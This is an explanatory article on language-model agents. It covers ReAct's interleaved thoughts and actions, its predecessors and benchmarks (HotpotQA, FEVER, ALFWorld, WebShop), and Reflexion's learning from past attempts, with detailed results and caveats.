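# ReAct prompting and learning rules from experience in language-model agents

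## Language-model agents before ReAct, and how they are tested

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task one step at a time. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a command to a robot, receives the result as text, and chooses again. Two methods for improving such agents, in their basic form, change only the text the model reads and leave the model itself unchanged. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model write short thoughts between its actions. ExpeL (2023) drew general rules in plain language from an agent's past attempts and gave them to the model when it began a new task. In 2026, researchers were still testing whether thoughts and rules make agents more dependable, and whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

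### The agent loop

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives every possible next word a probability. To generate text, a program picks one next word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a word at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same input can produce different outputs.

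The prompt is the text given to the model. It often contains exemplars, which are solved examples for the model to imitate, followed by the new problem. Exemplars don't change the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its probabilities. A model whose weights are kept fixed is called frozen. The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training and needs suitable data.

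An agent puts the model in a loop with an environment, which may be a website, a robot in a kitchen or a text game. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent receives an observation oₜ at step t and takes an action aₜ. Its context is the history up to that moment:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible action aₜ in the context cₜ. When the model is frozen, the policy is the model's next-word probabilities given a prompt containing the exemplars, the task and the history so far. A surrounding program, the harness, reads the action from the model's output, passes it to the environment and appends the new observation to the history.

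*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses an example from a household text game in which the task is to put a pillow on an armchair. The first observation, o₁, describes the agent's position in the middle of a room and lists the furniture in view. The action a₁ might be to go to the sofa, and o₂ would list what lies on it. If there is no pillow there, the agent has to look elsewhere and remember where it has already been. The complete record of an attempt is called a trajectory.

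Getting from cₜ to aₜ can take a lot of reasoning. The right action may depend on a detail from twenty steps earlier, or on a sub-goal that isn't in the history because the agent never wrote it down. By 2022, researchers had ways to make a model write out intermediate reasoning and ways to make it act, but they had developed the two largely separately.

### Reasoning without looking anything up

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the exemplars in the prompt. An ordinary exemplar gives a question and its answer, such as that Roger has 11 tennis balls if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. They added the intermediate steps: two cans of three make six balls, and five plus six is 11. When asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more, a model given ordinary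 exemplars answered 27. With the worked exemplars, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached the correct answer, 9.

Eight such exemplars more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The largest PaLM, a Google model, had 540 billion weights. Among 2022 models, the gain appeared only at around 100 billion weights. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains and did worse than they did with plain exemplars.

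Two control experiments tested why writing out the reasoning before the answer helped. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it the extra computation without the content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both performed about as well as ordinary prompting, so the benefit seems to have come from both the content of the reasoning and its position before the answer.

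Chains of thought sampled for the same question can go wrong in different ways. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question and took a majority vote over the final answers, on the theory that correct chains agree with one another more often than faulty ones do. This raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. Self-consistency requires answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It has no obvious counterpart for a long series of household actions, where two good attempts may have few steps in common.

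Neither technique let the model gather new information. All the facts in a chain of thought come from the model's weights or from the question. If the model writes a false date, later sentences build on it, and no outside source can correct the error. Voting helps when the samples make different mistakes, but forty samples from one model will not supply a fact the model never learned.

### Acting with little free reasoning

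*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with about ten commands, including ones to search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back and stop. No command let the model note a plan or a doubt, and the harness ignored any other text as an invalid action but counted it towards the step limit. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only record of its earlier steps was a written summary of the browser's state.

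The researchers judged that GPT-3 could not use this browser from exemplars alone because it had not been trained on the command format. They therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

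Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which recurs throughout later work on agents. The model acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and has its weights adjusted to make high-reward actions more likely. This requires a way to score the result, but no examples of the right action. In their experiments, it helped less than choosing the best of many answers. The approach was expensive either way, and a tool with different commands would presumably have needed its own demonstrations.

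*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that used a frozen language model to help choose actions for a kitchen robot. The robot had a list of trained skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan chose only from this list, because a plan written freely by the model might call for something the robot didn't have, such as a vacuum cleaner for a spilled drink. For each skill, the system multiplied two probabilities: the language model's estimate that the description was a sensible next step for the instruction, and a separate estimate, learned from the robot's experience, that the skill would succeed from where the robot stood. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, the system added its description to the prompt, and the process repeated until the top choice was "done". For the spilled drink, this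 produced a plan to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over.

Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the estimate of success, it chose a correct plan 67% of the time. The language model received no feedback on whether a skill had worked, so if the sponge slipped from the gripper, the robot continued the plan as though it were still holding the sponge.

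In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) closed that gap by adding feedback to the prompt after each action. The feedback covered whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. In 120 trials with a real kitchen robot, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Reporting success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding the list of objects raised it to 60.4%. Many of the trials included deliberate disturbances, which account for much of the difference. On disturbed tasks that combined moving about with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded, while the full system succeeded 75% of the time. People supplied the object descriptions, which somewhat inflates the result, and the model sometimes proposed skills for objects that were not there despite the feedback.

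The monologue in Inner Monologue consisted mostly of reports from outside the model. Yao and colleagues later made this criticism, which is largely fair, though reasoning and acting were less cleanly divided than the criticism suggests. In one version of Inner Monologue, for arranging blocks on a table, the model stated its goal in words before acting. In a variant of SayCan, the model wrote a one-line explanation before it planned, which helped with requests such as a drink without caffeine. But it wrote that explanation only once, before any action, and the goals stated in Inner Monologue covered little more than which block belonged where. None of these systems let the model write freely in the middle of a task, for instance to note that a search had failed and another spelling might work.

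### The tests

Four tests recur in the work on ReAct and ExpeL. Two concern facts in Wikipedia, and two concern longer series of actions.

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions whose answers generally require two Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the band's album "Apple". The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and an article on one of his albums gives the earlier band, Malfunkshun. Researchers testing agents usually supply only the question and leave the agent to search. They count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a correct answer worded differently can be marked wrong. Models such as PaLM also had Wikipedia in their training data, so a HotpotQA score depends on both what the agent looked up and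 what the model had already learned in training.

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, each to be labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One sample claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. The label is "supported" because one article places the riots in Los Angeles County and another lists that county as the most populous. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so blind guessing scores about 33%, which is the baseline for judging a score such as 60%.

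ALFWorld is the household game from the pillow example. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turned a simulated house into text, with commands such as going to a shelf, opening a drawer or heating an object in the microwave. There are six types of task:

- put an object somewhere
- examine it under a lamp
- clean it and put it somewhere
- heat it and put it somewhere
- cool it and put it somewhere
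- find two objects and put both somewhere

When a command fails, the game displays only "Nothing happens", without explaining why. A house can have more than 50 places to look, and even an expert program may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. The standard test is 134 "unseen" games, set in rooms that do not appear in the 3,553 training games.

In WebShop, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an imitation online shop from 1.18 million real products. (Shunyu Yao led both this work and ReAct.) A typical customer wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The agent can type searches and press buttons, and the attempt ends when it buys something. The reward is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, reduced if the product is of the wrong type:

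reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) ÷ (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

The sneaker request has four requirements: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. A waterproof pair in the right colour and within the price limit, but with hard soles, meets three of the four and earns 0.75.

Later work mostly uses more demanding environments. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. *ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, through 457 programming interfaces. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each of which the agent must resolve by writing a code change (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench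 Verified*, 2024). *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) puts the agent in customer service with a simulated customer who can also use tools, so the agent sometimes has to talk the customer through a repair.

OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had material faults in the tests or the description. That is enough to obscure small differences between strong agents.

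### Success rate and held-out tasks

The usual measure for an agent is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes in full. It gives no partial credit, so the hard-soled sneakers count as a failure. On WebShop, the best human shoppers averaged 82.1 out of 100 on the reward but fully succeeded only 59.6% of the time. The criteria for success vary by environment. WebArena checks the outcome, such as whether an order now exists, and accepts any route to it. For the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) lists two conditions: the company's database must be correct at the end, and the agent must have given the customer all the essential information.

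These percentages are imprecise because the test sets are small. ALFWorld's has 134 games, so one game changes the success rate by about 0.75 percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a standard error of about four points if the games are treated as a random sample. Some of the six task types have fewer than 20 games. A success rate from one attempt per task also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. The stricter measure pass^k accounts for this by requiring success on all k attempts.

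Tests of an agent that learns from experience can also mislead, because what it learned may apply only to tasks it has already tried. If an agent fails a game and notes that the pan was in the third cabinet, the note will help it when it replays that game but not in any other kitchen. To find out whether an agent has learned something general, researchers need held-out tasks, which they keep apart from everything the agent learned from. Thorne and colleagues kept the data apart in FEVER by letting each Wikipedia page used to generate claims appear in only one of the training, development and test sets.

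A held-out result is stronger evidence of generalization when the test tasks differ more from the training tasks. ALFWorld's unseen games have new rooms and layouts but belong to the same six types as the training games, so a high score on them is no evidence that an agent can handle other types. AppWorld tests broader generalization by adding 417 "challenge" tasks, which involve apps absent from the training tasks, to its 168 ordinary test tasks. WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, filled in with details such as the name of the site. Unless researchers put all the tasks from a template in either the training set or the test set, an agent can learn from one version of a task and be tested on another.

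## ReAct in 2022: thoughts written between actions

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets a model write free-form thoughts between its actions. Shunyu Yao, then at Princeton, developed it with colleagues there and at Google during an internship. A person solves a few tasks by hand and writes a thought next to some or all of the actions. These solved tasks go into the prompt as examples, and a frozen model imitates them on new tasks. The main experiments used the largest PaLM model, PaLM-540B.

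### The formal step

An ordinary agent picks each action from a set A of commands that the environment accepts, such as opening a drawer in ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is language, meaning any piece of text at all. At each step the model can produce a command from A or a thought from L. Unlike a command, a thought has no effect on the environment and brings no observation, so the only change is that the context grows by the thought itself:

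- after an action aₜ: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)
- after a thought âₜ: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought therefore adds no new facts about the environment. It can still help, because a language model chooses each word based on the text before it. Without thoughts, the model has to predict the right command directly from a long history, π(aₜ | cₜ). After a thought, the next command comes from π(a | cₜ, âₜ), and the context ends with something like a note that the knife is in hand and the sink comes next, which makes the right command easy to predict.

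L, the space of possible thoughts, is unlimited, and almost nothing in it is useful at any given moment. An agent would be very unlikely to find helpful thoughts by trial and error. ReAct therefore relies on a large model that can already produce sensible reasoning, and on a few exemplars that show the format.

The harness needs very little extra to handle thoughts. In the household game and the shop, the model writes a thought as a command beginning with "think", and the harness returns "OK." *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on models for industrial 3D printing, still describes the same formal step.

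### How often thoughts come, and what they do

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the exemplars have a thought before every action, which Yao and colleagues call dense thoughts. Household and shopping tasks can take dozens of actions, most of them routine, so their exemplars have sparse thoughts, placed only where a decision is needed. The model then determines when to write one. In one ALFWorld run printed in the paper, it wrote two thoughts at the start and then visited eleven places in a row without writing another.

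The thoughts in the exemplars do several different jobs:

- **Planning.** To put a clean lettuce on the dining table, the agent has to find a lettuce, take it, clean it in the sink and carry it to the table.
- **Supplying common sense.** A lettuce is more likely to be in the fridge or on the table than in most other places, so the search starts there.
- **Extracting information.** From a paragraph about a magazine, the thought keeps only the year it started.
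- **Tracking progress.** The lettuce is now clean, so the next step is to put it on the table.
- **Handling exceptions.** A page doesn't mention the fact the agent needs, so it should look for another phrase or open another page.
- **Drawing the conclusion.** One magazine started in 1844 and the other in 1989, so the first is older.

Only the common-sense thoughts add knowledge from the model's weights. The others restate or combine what is already in the context.

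### One question, step by step

For the two Wikipedia tests, the agent has three commands. The command search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the article with that title, or five similar titles if no such article exists. The command lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser. The command finish[answer] ends the attempt. These commands are much weaker than the search systems available in 2022. Yao and colleagues chose them to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to reason its way to each page.

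One of the six HotpotQA exemplars is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
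| 2 | The text doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look for it on the page | lookup[eastern sector] | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so find their elevation | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two distinct regions |
| 4 | The right one is in the United States | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
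| 5 | That range is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

In its thought at step 1, the agent lays out a plan before it knows the name of the area. In its thought at step 2, it notes what is missing from the page and uses that to form a new command, and the resulting observation supplies the name. Yao and colleagues describe using thoughts to guide actions as reasoning to act, and using observations to inform thoughts as acting to reason.

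The Act baseline uses the same exemplars with only the thoughts deleted. The Colorado exemplar keeps its five commands and still ends with the correct answer, because a person wrote it. The model has trouble when it must produce such a sequence itself.

### Where the Act baseline goes wrong

One FEVER claim states that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. Both agents searched for the title. The ReAct agent wrote that the page dated the film to 2007, so it could not be from 2010, and correctly answered that the evidence refutes the claim. The Act agent immediately answered "supports" after the search. It had found the evidence it needed but failed to compare the two dates.

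The main illustration in the ReAct paper is a HotpotQA question with the same weakness. The question is what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was originally made for. The program is Front Row, a media player for Macs, and the answer is the keyboard function keys, as *ALR²* (2024) reports along with the supporting facts. The Act agent took three actions and then gave a wrong answer. In *ALR²*, a model that first retrieved facts and then reasoned from them also answered incorrectly, with "Siri Remote". An agent in *TIMA* (2026) still approaches the question as ReAct does, with a thought and then a search.

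In longer tasks, the Act agent also loses track of where it is. In one ALFWorld game, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The Act agent found a knife on its second move and picked it up. It then walked to another countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink, but it wasn't at the sink, so the game displayed "Nothing happens." Still holding the first knife, the agent tried to take a second one and failed. It then went back for the first knife, which was no longer there, and returned to the countertop to try cleaning again. It repeated these steps until the end.

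The ReAct agent was slower to find the knife. It checked six cabinets and three drawers before the countertops, and it walked past six closed cabinets and drawers without opening them. But once it had the knife, it wrote that the next step was to go to the sink and clean the knife. It did so, wrote that the knife was clean, and put it on a countertop.

Deleting the thoughts from the exemplars keeps the Act agent from writing thoughts, but it also removes the explanations from the exemplars it sees. One FEVER exemplar tests the claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the American chart in 2003. The search confirms that it reached number two, but the label is "not enough information". The ReAct version includes a thought explaining that the retrieved sentence gives no year. Without that thought, as in the Act version, the label looks like a mistake. Some of ReAct's advantage could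 therefore come from its more informative exemplars rather than from the thoughts the model writes.

### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues built the other baselines by deleting more or different parts of the same exemplars. Chain of thought keeps the reasoning and drops the commands and observations. The direct-answer baseline keeps only the question and the answer. For self-consistency, they sampled 21 chains of thought for each question.

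| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act baseline | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beats the Act baseline by about two points on both tests. Its results against methods that look nothing up are mixed. On FEVER, ReAct scores 4.6 points higher than a single chain of thought, but only half a point higher than voting over 21 chains. On HotpotQA, it scores lower than chain of thought and even lower than PaLM answering from memory, so access to Wikipedia through these three commands made PaLM slightly worse on that test.

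Yao and colleagues suggest that lookup matters more for FEVER because a true claim and a false one may differ by a single detail, such as a date. All these prompted results were far below the 67.5% and 89.5% scored by specialised systems. In a Google blog post, Yao and colleagues note that those systems had trained on roughly 140,000 and 90,000 examples, while ReAct used six and three exemplars.

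Exact match can also mark an agent's answer wrong when the agent looks up information newer than the reference answer. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created. Only ReAct found the current figure, which didn't match the reference answer.

### How the failures differ

Similar scores can hide different kinds of mistake. To find out, Yao and colleagues took 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts each from ReAct and chain of thought, 200 in all, and labelled them by hand. The causes of failure were:

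| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reasoning or facts (hallucination) | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer, worded differently | 29% | 28% |

Hallucination was the largest cause of failure for chain of thought, accounting for 56% of its failures, while the labellers found no cases among the ReAct failures. For example, when asked what year a scientific journal from a Bronx organisation first appeared, the chain-of-thought model wrote 1916, but the reference answer is 1909. With about 50 failures per method, each percentage could be off by several points, but a 56-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

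The ReAct agent did sometimes rely on memory. Of its correct answers, 6% rested on invented facts or faulty reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. In one example, the agent had to say which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. Its search for *San Marco* led to a district of Venice, and its search for *About Time* found nothing. The agent then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* was older, which was correct even though neither fact was about the games.

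Reasoning errors were about three times as common in ReAct's failures as in those of chain-of-thought prompting. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which gives the model less freedom to structure an argument. The agent also sometimes planned poorly. One question listed nine members of the cast of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The agent planned to search for all nine in turn, although it was limited to seven steps, instead of starting with the obvious search for the musical.

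A frequent error peculiar to ReAct is looping, in which the model keeps writing the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and suggested that other decoding methods might help, but they didn't test the explanation. It is plausible. If a search returns the same unhelpful result, the context ends almost as it did a step earlier, so the most probable continuation is likely to be the same too. Each repetition also gives the model another example of the pattern to imitate.

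Unhelpful searches caused another 23% of the failures, and the agent had trouble recovering from them. One example from FEVER is the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space programme. The agent searched for "Soyuz" and got a page about the word, then searched for the American programme and got a result that didn't mention Soyuz, so it answered that it lacked the information. Yet PaLM had the relevant fact, because its chain of thought on the same claim said that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft, although it then wrongly answered "supports".

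The last row of the table concerns the scoring. One agent's answer, "Israeli", was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Israel-American". If the hand-labelled shares hold for the whole test, counting such answers as correct would raise both methods' scores to nearly 50%, still about level with each other.

### Switching between search and memory

ReAct's facts were better grounded, but chain of thought was better at constructing an argument. Yao and colleagues therefore combined ReAct with self-consistency, using two simple rules to decide when to switch between them.

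When ReAct goes first, the agent searches as usual. If it hasn't answered after seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER, the system discards the attempt and takes a majority vote over the answers from several chains of thought (self-consistency). More steps did not improve ReAct's results, so an attempt that reaches the limit is probably stuck. This combination scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, the best of the prompted methods, 7.7 points above ReAct alone and 1.7 above self-consistency alone.

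When self-consistency runs first, the system samples n chains and counts the answers. If the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, it passes the question to ReAct. With 21 chains, the system accepts an answer that appears eleven times, but if the most common answer appears only ten times, it uses ReAct to search Wikipedia. The rule treats disagreement among the samples as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. This method was the best on FEVER, at 64.6%, which is 3.7 points above ReAct alone and 4.2 above self-consistency alone.

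Both combinations also needed fewer samples. With three to five chains, they matched what self-consistency achieved with 21.

Each rule misses some errors. The step limit catches only attempts that end without an answer, so it would not have helped with the Soyuz claim, where the agent quickly gave the wrong label. If most of the sampled chains contain the same false fact, the vote shows strong agreement and the agent never searches. Still, these simple rules improved on plain ReAct by more than thoughts had improved on the Act baseline. For questions about well-known facts, much of the benefit came from deciding when to look something up.

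### Results in the house and the shop

ReAct succeeded most clearly on tasks with longer series of actions. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games for each of the six task types. Each prompt contained two of the three games, in either order, which made six possible prompts per type. The Act baseline used the same games without the thoughts.

ReAct completed 57% of the 134 test games on average across the six prompts, and 71% with the best prompt. Its worst prompt completed 48%, only about four games more than the best Act prompt, which completed 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories per task type, completed 37% in the best of eight runs.

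The average is the fairer figure for ReAct, because no one knows in advance which prompt will work best. Yao and colleagues give no average for Act, but they report that ReAct's relative gain over Act ranged from 33% to 90% across the six trials, with a mean of 62%. That suggests an average of around 35% for Act and a typical gap of about 20 points.

The results by task type favor ReAct less than the totals do. On the best score for each type, ReAct and Act tie at 41% on games with two objects, and they are within six points of each other on putting an object somewhere and on examining one under a lamp. The large gaps are in cleaning, heating and cooling, where the agent has to do something to the object before putting it down and most needs to remember what it has already done. Act's best scores by type average 64%, well above its overall 45%, so they must come from different prompts. Act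 could do well on most types with a lucky choice of exemplars, while ReAct depended less on which exemplars were chosen.

With a single exemplar, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40.0% of 500 WebShop test instructions, compared with 30.1% for Act. An agent trained on 1,012 human demonstrations succeeded 29.1% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning did not improve on that. The average reward rose less, from 62.3 with Act to 66.6 with ReAct, so the thoughts mainly turned nearly right purchases into completely right ones. Expert human shoppers, who looked at more products and rephrased their searches more often, succeeded 59.6% of the time.

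One instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of freeze-dried banana chips in apple-cinnamon flavour for under 50 dollars. The Act agent bought the first result, a 100-pack of strawberry-banana crisps for 85 dollars, and earned a reward of 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote a line on why each of the first three results didn't quite match, then opened the most promising one. It found apple cinnamon among the flavours, selected that and the sixteen-pack, and earned the full reward.

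The method also worked with a second model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, though its results were mixed compared with PaLM's. In the ReAct paper's appendix, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than PaLM on HotpotQA and clearly higher on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%). *ReAct Prompting*, the paper's code repository, reports lower scores for GPT-3 on the other two tests, FEVER (54% against 62.2%) and WebShop (35.8% against 40%).

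### Does the kind of thought matter?

Inner Monologue had already added text between a robot's actions, so Yao and colleagues needed to show that ReAct's freer thoughts did more. To test this, they rewrote the thoughts in the same solved ALFWorld games, limiting them to breaking down the current goal and naming the current sub-goal. The agent repeated these thoughts at almost every step. It could not use them to note that a sub-goal was complete, work out the next one, or suggest where an object might be.

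This version completed 53% of games with its best prompt and 48% on average, compared with 71% and 57% for ReAct. ReAct did better on five of the six task types. On the sixth, cleaning, the version with narrow thoughts completed 68% of games and ReAct completed 58%.

The narrow version's attempt at the clean-knife game shows how a thought can do harm. The task was to find a knife and then clean it, but the agent wrote that it needed to find a clean knife. This imprecise wording left out the cleaning step, and every later thought repeated the error. The agent picked up the dirty knife, put it on the countertop and wrote that it still needed to put it there. It then tried the same command over and over, and nothing happened each time.

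The two agents differed in the range of things their thoughts could cover and in how often they wrote them, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Yao and colleagues present it as a comparison between internal reasoning and reactions to external feedback, but it tests less than that because ALFWorld returns the same observations to both agents. It is still good evidence that extra text between actions is not enough by itself, and that the content matters.

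### Training smaller models on ReAct trajectories

Prompting alone worked badly on smaller models. On HotpotQA, with PaLM models of 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four methods, behind direct answers, chain of thought and Act. The smaller models couldn't learn both how to reason and how to use the commands from a few examples.

Fine-tuning reversed the order. Writing thousands of trajectories by hand would have taken a lot of work, so Yao and colleagues had the largest PaLM model generate them with the ReAct prompt and kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer. They then trained the smaller models to reproduce each full trajectory of thoughts, actions and observations from the question alone. They did the same for the other three methods.

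After this training, ReAct was the best of the four methods at both model sizes. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method on the 540-billion-parameter one.

Training on direct answers or chains of thought gave much poorer results. These models began to get worse after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, whereas ReAct and Act generally kept improving with more steps and more data. Yao and colleagues argue that a model trained on answers memorises facts, some of them false, that are of little use for a new question. They say that training on trajectories instead teaches a model how to find facts, which works for any question of the same sort.

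The result is limited because training and testing both used HotpotQA, so the models learned to handle new questions of the same kind with the same three commands. Keeping only trajectories with correct answers also lets through some with bad reasoning, such as the one about the board games. But the experiment pointed towards later models that developers trained to reason between tool calls. It also suggests that ReAct's poor results on small models came from prompting and that training could improve them.

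### Claims about robustness and interpretability

Yao and colleagues made two broader claims for ReAct, and their experiments support each only in part.

Yao and his colleagues described ReAct as robust, with strong generalization to new task instances from one to six exemplars. In a later *research statement*, Yao wrote that thoughts help agents generalize better in new scenarios. ReAct beat Act with all six ALFWorld prompts, but its success rate ranged from 48% to 71% depending on which two solved games the prompt contained and in what order. That is a wide range for prompts written by the same people in the same style. The exemplars always came from the same task type as the test game, so an agent told to cool an apple had just read two solved cooling games. The results therefore show generalization to new rooms and objects, but they don't show whether the thoughts would help with a new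 type of task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success to this similarity between exemplar and task.

Yao and colleagues also claimed that ReAct makes an agent interpretable and controllable. A person can read the thoughts to see which facts came from the environment, which came from the model's memory, and the basis for each decision. They showed that a person can also correct the agent by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed after writing a thought that contained an invented fact. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent changed course and completed the task. Editing the two thoughts took much less work than typing dozens of commands.

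That demonstration is some evidence that thoughts influence actions, at least when someone rewrites them. But it comes from a single game, and it doesn't establish that an agent's own thoughts give the real reasons for its actions. A model could write a sensible explanation for a command it would have chosen anyway. In 2022, the case for interpretability rested mostly on how easily people could read the trajectories.

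## ExpeL in 2023: turning past runs into rules

A ReAct agent begins every task with the same exemplars and no record of its earlier attempts, so it can repeat the same mistake across tasks. Two methods from 2023, Reflexion and ExpeL, had a model write lessons from past attempts and put them in the prompt. Reflexion used the lessons for another try at the same task. ExpeL built on Reflexion and looked for lessons that would also apply to other tasks.

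### Reflexion: another try at the same task

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) put a ReAct agent inside an outer loop. After each attempt, an evaluator decides whether the agent failed. If it did, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a reflection, a short note on what went wrong and what to try next. The harness then resets the environment, adds the reflection to the prompt and runs the agent again. In ALFWorld and HotpotQA, the prompt kept only the last three reflections because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text.

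The evaluator can be simple. For HotpotQA, it checks the agent's answer against the reference answer. For ALFWorld, it stops the attempt if the agent repeats an action more than three times with the same result or takes more than 30 actions.

In one ALFWorld game, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1. It took the mug but overlooked the lamp on the same desk and went to look for one on desk 2. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the agent wrote that it had found one and tried twice to switch it on. After this failure, the model wrote that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there next time. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

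The reflection contains a diagnosis and a fact, but only the fact, that the lamp was on desk 1, seems to have helped. The agent again took the mug before using the lamp, so the order of the two was not the problem. The lamp's location is useless in any other room, and Reflexion has no step that would turn such a note into a general lesson. It also starts each new task with an empty memory.

The method worked well when the agent could retry a task. With GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games within 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than a ReAct agent that could also retry but wrote no reflections. These totals count a game as solved if any trial succeeds, so they aren't comparable with the single-attempt rates that Yao and colleagues reported. On 100 HotpotQA questions, reflections raised the ReAct agent's score from 26% to 38% with gpt-3.5-turbo and from 39% to 51% with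 GPT-4. Without reflections, the agents solved none of the questions they retried after failing the first time.

Reflexion depends on reliable feedback. In the HotpotQA experiment, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer was right. Someone who needs the answer usually can't tell it that. Shinn and colleagues tested how much feedback matters on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one try and 68% with Reflexion, which had the model write its own tests. When they removed the tests and kept the reflections, the score fell to 52%, apparently because the model kept changing programs that were already correct.

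Reflexion also failed on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They blamed the shop's search engine, which requires more varied queries than the agent tried. The method is still used where an agent can repeat a task. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines it with a ReAct agent and keeps the same limit of three reflections.

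### Gathering experience

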